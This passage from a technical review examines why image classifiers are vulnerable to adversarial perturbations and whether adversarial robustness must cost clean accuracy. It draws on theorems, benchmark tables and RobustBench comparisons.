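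A shortage of data cannot explain this fragility either, because a nearest-neighbour classifier given the same examples is robust if the clusters are tight. The theorem is also consistent with attacks transferring between networks, because the same perturbation, with its sign reversed for the other class, works on nearly all inputs and on every network that training could produce.

Vardi and colleagues tested whether their result holds beyond the conditions their theorem covers. They trained networks on up to d^1.5 random points in d dimensions, with d between 100 and 1,000. A single small perturbation changed the network's answers for all the training examples with margins near the smallest, which made up at least 92% of the training set. Networks with 100 neurons were about as fragile as those with 8,000. The prediction held in these experiments, which used only synthetic data.

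### Changing the activation or the labels

If implicit bias causes fragility, changing the bias should restore robustness without adversarial training. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, did this by replacing the ReLU with

max(0, w·x)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹

With p = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU. With a larger p, a neuron responds much less to inputs that are only weakly aligned with its weights. In the example with 100 clusters, moving 0.02 towards a wrong centre adds 0.02 to a ReLU's output but only 0.000008 when p = 3, so fifty such changes add only 0.0004 in total.

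Min and Vidal conjectured that ReLU neurons learn the average of each class's cluster centres, while neurons with p = 3 learn the individual centres. They proved that, with k clusters, a classifier that uses the averages fails at a perturbation length of about 1/√k, which is 0.10 for 100 clusters. One that uses the individual centres fails at about 0.71, half the distance between centres. They proved only part of the conjecture about what training learns, but simulations with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions agreed with it.

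They then trained networks to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, so that each class contained five natural clusters. Robust accuracy rose with p, and clean accuracy was slightly higher than with ReLUs. They saw the same pattern when classifying features extracted from Caltech256, a collection of object photographs, after merging its 256 classes into ten.

As predicted, a different activation helped in both tests, but the evidence for the mechanism is weaker. On MNIST, the neurons did not learn individual digits. The new activation also helped when each digit was its own class, a task that does not fit the theory's assumptions about clusters. It may therefore work mainly by suppressing weak responses, as de Alfaro's RBFI units do, however the clusters are arranged.

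Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved that gradient descent leads neurons to average the cluster centres. They report signs of this averaging on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and argue that more detailed labels can improve robustness by training the network to separate the clusters. Detailed labels are unlikely to be enough for photographs. ImageNet already has separate labels for more than a hundred breeds of dog, and standard networks trained on it are still fragile.

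A more specific test would check whether the perturbation needed to fool a network shrinks roughly as 1/√k, where k is the number of categories in each class. Researchers could merge ImageNet categories into classes of 5, 20 or 80 and train standard networks on them. Many accounts are consistent with larger classes being more fragile, but the 1/√k rate comes from the theorems on clusters.

Changing the loss can also change which solution gradient descent reaches. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) analyses a simplified transformer that receives labelled examples as part of its input. When gradient flow trains its last layer on an adversarial loss, the model approaches the most robust classifier possible for the data. The theorem covers a linear model and artificial data, but it shows that gradient descent does not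 always lead to a fragile solution.

### Networks that use only part of the evidence

Implicit bias can also determine which features a network uses. In experiments on simplicity bias, researchers joined an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. Images in one class showed a 0 and a car, and images in the other showed a 1 and a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. After training four standard convolutional networks, the researchers shuffled one half among the test images. Shuffling the photographs left the networks' scores perfect, while shuffling the digits reduced them to roughly chance, because the networks had not used the photographs at all.

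Ignoring useful evidence can reduce robustness. Suppose n independent features each equal +1 in one class and −1 in the other. A classifier that uses one of them fails after a perturbation of length 1, while a classifier that adds them all withstands perturbations up to length √n. But a simple feature can also be robust. A 0 and a 1 differ in many high-contrast pixels, so a network that relies on the digit could be harder to fool than one that relies on the photograph. Simplicity bias should make a network fragile only when the simplest feature is also easy to change, and the shuffling test does not measure how easily a feature can be changed.

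Gao and colleagues also attribute adversarial examples to neglected evidence. They base their account, feature compression, on several theorems. The simplest theorem concerns a network trained on d random examples, each with d values and a class of its own. The network must give the correct class a score of 1 and all others exactly 0.

In a linear network, this requirement means that the score for each class must be zero on the other d − 1 examples, so it can respond only to the one direction perpendicular to all of them. For d = 3,072, an example has a length of about 55, but its component in that direction is typically only about 1. Removing this component reduces the correct score to zero, and a slightly different perturbation of similar size gives another class the highest score. A nearest-neighbour classifier uses all the differences between examples and withstands perturbations of up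 to about 39.

This version depends heavily on having as many examples as dimensions. With half as many examples, the usable component would have a length of about 39, and a linear network with the smallest possible weights would be far more robust. Other theorems in the same paper cover nonlinear networks and much larger numbers of examples, under different assumptions.

Gao's team reports that the theory closely matches the behaviour of trained networks, including ImageNet classifiers. This supports the predictions about how easily networks' outputs change, but it cannot confirm that networks fall short of the optimal classifier by a factor of √d, because nobody knows the optimal classifier for ImageNet. Researchers could test this directly with Richardson and Weiss's synthetic faces, for which the optimal classifier is known, by varying the image size and comparing trained networks with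 that optimum.

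## Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, for example, lost about eight percentage points. Most explanations of adversarial examples can account for some loss, but they disagree about whether it could be eliminated.

- If networks gain accuracy from fragile patterns, as Ilyas's team argues, a robust classifier has to give those patterns up. Some loss should remain however much data it trains on.
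- If training data are merely scarce, the loss should shrink as researchers add more.
- If the classes lie far enough apart, some classifier is both accurate and robust, and the loss comes only from the way people train networks.

This would be a crucial experiment if anyone could train on unlimited data.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a constructed task in which robustness must lower accuracy. Each input belongs to class y = +1 or y = −1. One reliable feature, x₁, equals y on 95% of inputs and −y on the rest. Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η = 3/√d.

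With d = 10,000, η is 0.03, and the sign of a single weak feature matches the class only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the class on 99.87% of inputs. A classifier trained only for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. On an input of class +1, the attacker lowers each weak feature by 0.06, which moves their average from 0.03 to −0.03. A classifier that uses this average is right only 0.13% of the time. The same change moves the reliable feature, x₁, only from 1 to 0.94, so a classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

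No way of combining the features avoids the conflict. Tsipras's team proved that a classifier with a clean error of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. At 99% clean accuracy the limit is 19%, and at 96% it is 76%. To reach 99%, a classifier must classify by the weak features on at least four-fifths of the inputs where x₁ is wrong. But an attacker can take an input where x₁ is right and change the weak features so that it looks just like one of those. The classifier then uses the weak features again and gets the input wrong. More data cannot help, because the limit applies even when the distributions are known exactly.

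The team found similar behaviour in linear classifiers on MNIST. Standard training on only the features that correlated well with the label gave a robust classifier. As they added weaker features, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

The accuracy a classifier must lose to become robust depends on the 95% figure, which is an assumption of the model. If robust features identified the class 99.9% of the time, a classifier could use them alone and lose at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for photographs.

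### The distance between classes

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) objected that real classes don't seem to overlap, whereas the classes in this model do because a normal distribution has no edge. In four data sets, they measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. As in Bhagoji's method, the threshold for this distance is twice the attacker's budget, because an attacker can alter both images.

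| Data set | Budget | Twice the budget | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a handful of very noisy pictures and duplicates with conflicting labels. The MNIST and ImageNet budgets are smaller than the usual 0.3 and 4/255, but the classes would still be separate at those values.

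Separation between classes guarantees that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. If every possible image of one class is at least 2r from every possible image of any other, a classifier that picks the class with the closest possible image withstands any change smaller than r. Richardson and Weiss's optimal classifier was robust for the same reason. For CIFAR-10, the measured distance of 0.212 would allow changes of up to 0.106, or 27 brightness levels, which is more than three times the usual limit.

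However, the measurements cover only a sample of images, while the theorem concerns all possible images. A sample from Tsipras's model would pass the same test. Among 60,000 inputs with 10,000 weak features each, the closest two would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, over 30 times the 0.12 that an attacker needs. Yet every classifier for that task must give up accuracy to gain robustness, so large distances between sampled images cannot rule out a necessary trade-off.

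They also do not show that anyone could learn the perfect classifier. As a control, Yang's team gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, and the smallest distance from a test image to a differently labelled training image was still 0.098, well above 0.062. By the same argument, a perfect robust classifier exists for these random labels, although no training method could predict them for new images.

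To show that ordinary networks can represent such a classifier, the team trained one with the CIFAR-10 test images included. It scored 100% on those images, and 99.99% when they were attacked. A network with the same design and training objective, trained without the test images, scored 83.87% and 41.75%. The first network could have scored well by memorising the test labels. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that, even for separated classes, robustness on new images can require an exponentially larger network than robustness on the training images.

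MNIST images of different digits differ by more than 0.7 in at least one pixel, but smaller changes can alter the digit people see. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered 100 MNIST digits by up to 0.3 per pixel. People read a different digit in 21% of cases when a program chose the changes and 26% when the researchers made them by hand. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. A network that gives the same answer for every change within these limits is therefore wrong about some of the altered images.

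### Whether more data removes the cost

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which adversarial training can reduce accuracy even though a function that is both accurate and robust exists. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, the correct output is the nearest whole number, and an attacker can shift the input by less than 0.5. The correct function is a staircase that is flat around each whole number, so these shifts don't change its output. Standard training fits a straight line, which needs few examples and is right on nearly all inputs. Adversarial training has to fit the flat steps, and with 40 examples it produces an irregular staircase that does badly on new inputs. With 25,000 examples, adversarial training does better than standard training.

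They then trained CIFAR-10 networks on subsets of the training images. As the subsets grew, the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training shrank. On the full set, the robust network classified every training image correctly even under attack, as Schmidt's network nearly had. Its lower clean accuracy on test images was therefore a failure to generalise.

Tsipras and colleagues had reported the opposite trend. In their experiments, adversarial training raised accuracy when there was little training data, most clearly on MNIST, and lowered it as the training set grew. When Raghunathan and colleagues repeated the MNIST test, the adversarially trained network was more accurate than the standard one, and the gap shrank as data increased. They traced the difference between the two studies to a starting point that made training work better, so the loss of accuracy on MNIST was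 probably avoidable. The two groups' trends on CIFAR-10 still conflict.

The same group tested unlabelled data in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020), using Carmon's method and the same 500,000 extra images. TRADES, in the table, is a variant of adversarial training that penalises any difference between the network's outputs for an image and for its attacked version.

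| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy without extra images | Clean accuracy with extra images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 96.4% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 91.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 89.7% |

With the extra images, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 4.6 points instead of 7.9, and TRADES lowered it by 6.7 instead of 11.2. Robust accuracy rose from 45.8% to 58.5% with adversarial training and from 55.4% to 63.1% with TRADES. The extra images also improved the standard network, so comparing adversarial training's 91.8% with the original 95.2% would understate the loss.

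The drop in accuracy from making a model robust therefore shrinks with more data on CIFAR-10, as predicted. Raghunathan and colleagues also suggest that the drop would vanish with unlimited data. They proved this for a form of linear regression, but for photographs it is an extrapolation, and the drop could instead level off above zero.

There are theorems both for and against a necessary trade-off between robustness and accuracy. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* proves that its model loses a fixed amount of clean accuracy even with unlimited data, except in one special case. The trade-off may also be limited to some images. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses examples whose useful signal is smaller than the attacker's budget. Training on more of these examples raises clean accuracy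 on them but lowers robust accuracy.

By contrast, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, study classifiers that can take any shape. They prove that the boundary of the most robust classifier lies within a distance of order ε, the maximum perturbation size, of the most accurate boundary if that boundary is smooth, and of order √ε if it has corners. The loss of accuracy therefore shrinks as ε decreases. But the constant in the smooth case grows with the number of dimensions, so the bound may be too loose to be informative for images at ε = 8/255. The version for finite data also requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with dimension. For 20-dimensional data at ε = 0.031, that number is more than 10⁴⁵, ignoring constants.

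### The cost in 186 robust networks

For VanillaBench, Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust networks from RobustBench with published figures for standard networks. He found a standard network of the same or a similar design for 184 of them. The table includes CIFAR-100, a dataset of pictures like those in CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes.

| Data set and budget | Robust networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean loss against a matched design | Mean loss, exact matches only |
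|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 3.50 points | 4.04 points (9 networks) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 7.59 points | 7.92 points (41 networks) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 8.52 points | 8.52 points (30 networks) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 17.47 points | 13.96 points (10 networks) |

The gap in clean accuracy between robust and standard networks has narrowed, though unevenly. The mean clean accuracy of new robust CIFAR-10 networks was 84.56% in 2020, 93.16% in 2023 and 91.42% in 2024. On ImageNet, the mean rose from 60.25% in 2020 to 77.35% in 2024. Over the same period, the best standard accuracy stayed at 99.50% on CIFAR-10 and rose only from 90.20% to 91.00% on ImageNet. Some of the narrowing may come from better network designs, which would raise standard accuracy too.

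The most robust networks are also more accurate than average. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 have a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%, about six points above the mean for all 98 networks. Better methods and more data have improved clean and robust accuracy together.

Bunzel counts two robust networks that beat their matched baselines, by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 in the ℓ2 norm and by 0.39 on ImageNet. His results include a third, the most robust CIFAR-10 network in the ℓ2 norm, which is 0.17 points ahead with a clean accuracy of 95.51%. Both CIFAR-10 networks were only approximately matched to their baselines. Every robust network with an exact match in that norm is at least 0.84 points behind. He does not name the ImageNet network, so it is unclear how robust it is.

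### Problems with the comparison

Ninety-four of the 184 matches are approximate. Bunzel found no published accuracy for a standard WideResNet-70-16, a very large design common among robust CIFAR networks, and used that of the smaller WideResNet-40-8. A standard network of the full size might be more accurate, which would make the true loss of accuracy larger than estimated.

On CIFAR-100, the substitution seems to have introduced an error in the other direction. The most robust network there scores 75.13%, which Bunzel puts 20.21 points below its baseline. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, the same figure he gives for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. This cannot be right for CIFAR-100, where the closely related WideResNet-28-10 scores 80.75%. Compared with that network, the loss would be 5.6 points. The mean loss of 17.47 points is therefore probably too high. The 13.96 from exact matches is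 safer, although it comes from only ten networks.

Extra training data distort the comparison too. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR networks used additional data, and their standard counterparts mostly did not. Since standard networks also improve with more images, the published gaps understate how much accuracy those robust networks lose. The ImageNet comparison is cleaner, because 29 of the 30 robust networks there used no extra data. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) offers a still better comparison, because it applied both standard and adversarial training to the same three ImageNet designs. Standard training gave 80.4% to 82.7% accuracy, and the paper put the loss from adversarial training at about 10 points.

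Some of the smallest gaps come from hybrids. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) runs a standard and a robust network side by side and mixes their output probabilities, giving the robust one at least half the weight. Robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. The method exaggerates this difference, so the standard network determines the answer mainly when the robust one has low confidence. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the hybrid's clean accuracy is 0.11 points below its approximate baseline, while the smallest loss among models with exactly matched baselines is 2.18 points.

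On CIFAR-100, the hybrid gained 7.86 points of clean accuracy over the best single robust network and lost 0.87 points of robust accuracy. In Tsipras's model, raising clean accuracy from 95% to 96% lowers robust accuracy by at least 19 points. The loss is so much larger there because the reliable feature gives no indication of when it is wrong, whereas a real robust network's confidence does. Much of the loss of clean accuracy in ordinary robust networks is therefore avoidable. The hybrid still gets its extra accuracy from a fragile network, as Ilyas's account would suggest, but it uses that network mostly on images that the robust one would have got wrong anyway.

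### How much of the cost is necessary

The pattern suggests that scarce data and imperfect training cause much of the loss in accuracy. The loss shrank when researchers added unlabelled images, and it shrank again over the years while the perturbation budgets stayed the same. A large, fixed loss would not have shrunk, but a smaller one may still be unavoidable. The most robust CIFAR-10 network classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, so any unavoidable loss at its level of robustness is at most 6.4 percentage points. It could be larger at higher levels.

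A persistent accuracy gap between robust and standard networks does not prove that robustness requires any loss of accuracy, because each trained network shows only what one method achieved. A proof requires a limit that holds for every classifier, as in Tsipras's model. For photographs under ℓ∞ attacks, the lower bound on error that Bhagoji's team developed is close to zero. On Richardson and Weiss's synthetic images, adversarial training left a gap even though the optimal classifier was both robust and accurate.

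Ilyas's account correctly implies that robust networks will be less accurate, but so do the competing explanations. Only Ilyas's account predicts that some of the lost accuracy would remain lost even with unlimited data, and no one has tested this on photographs.
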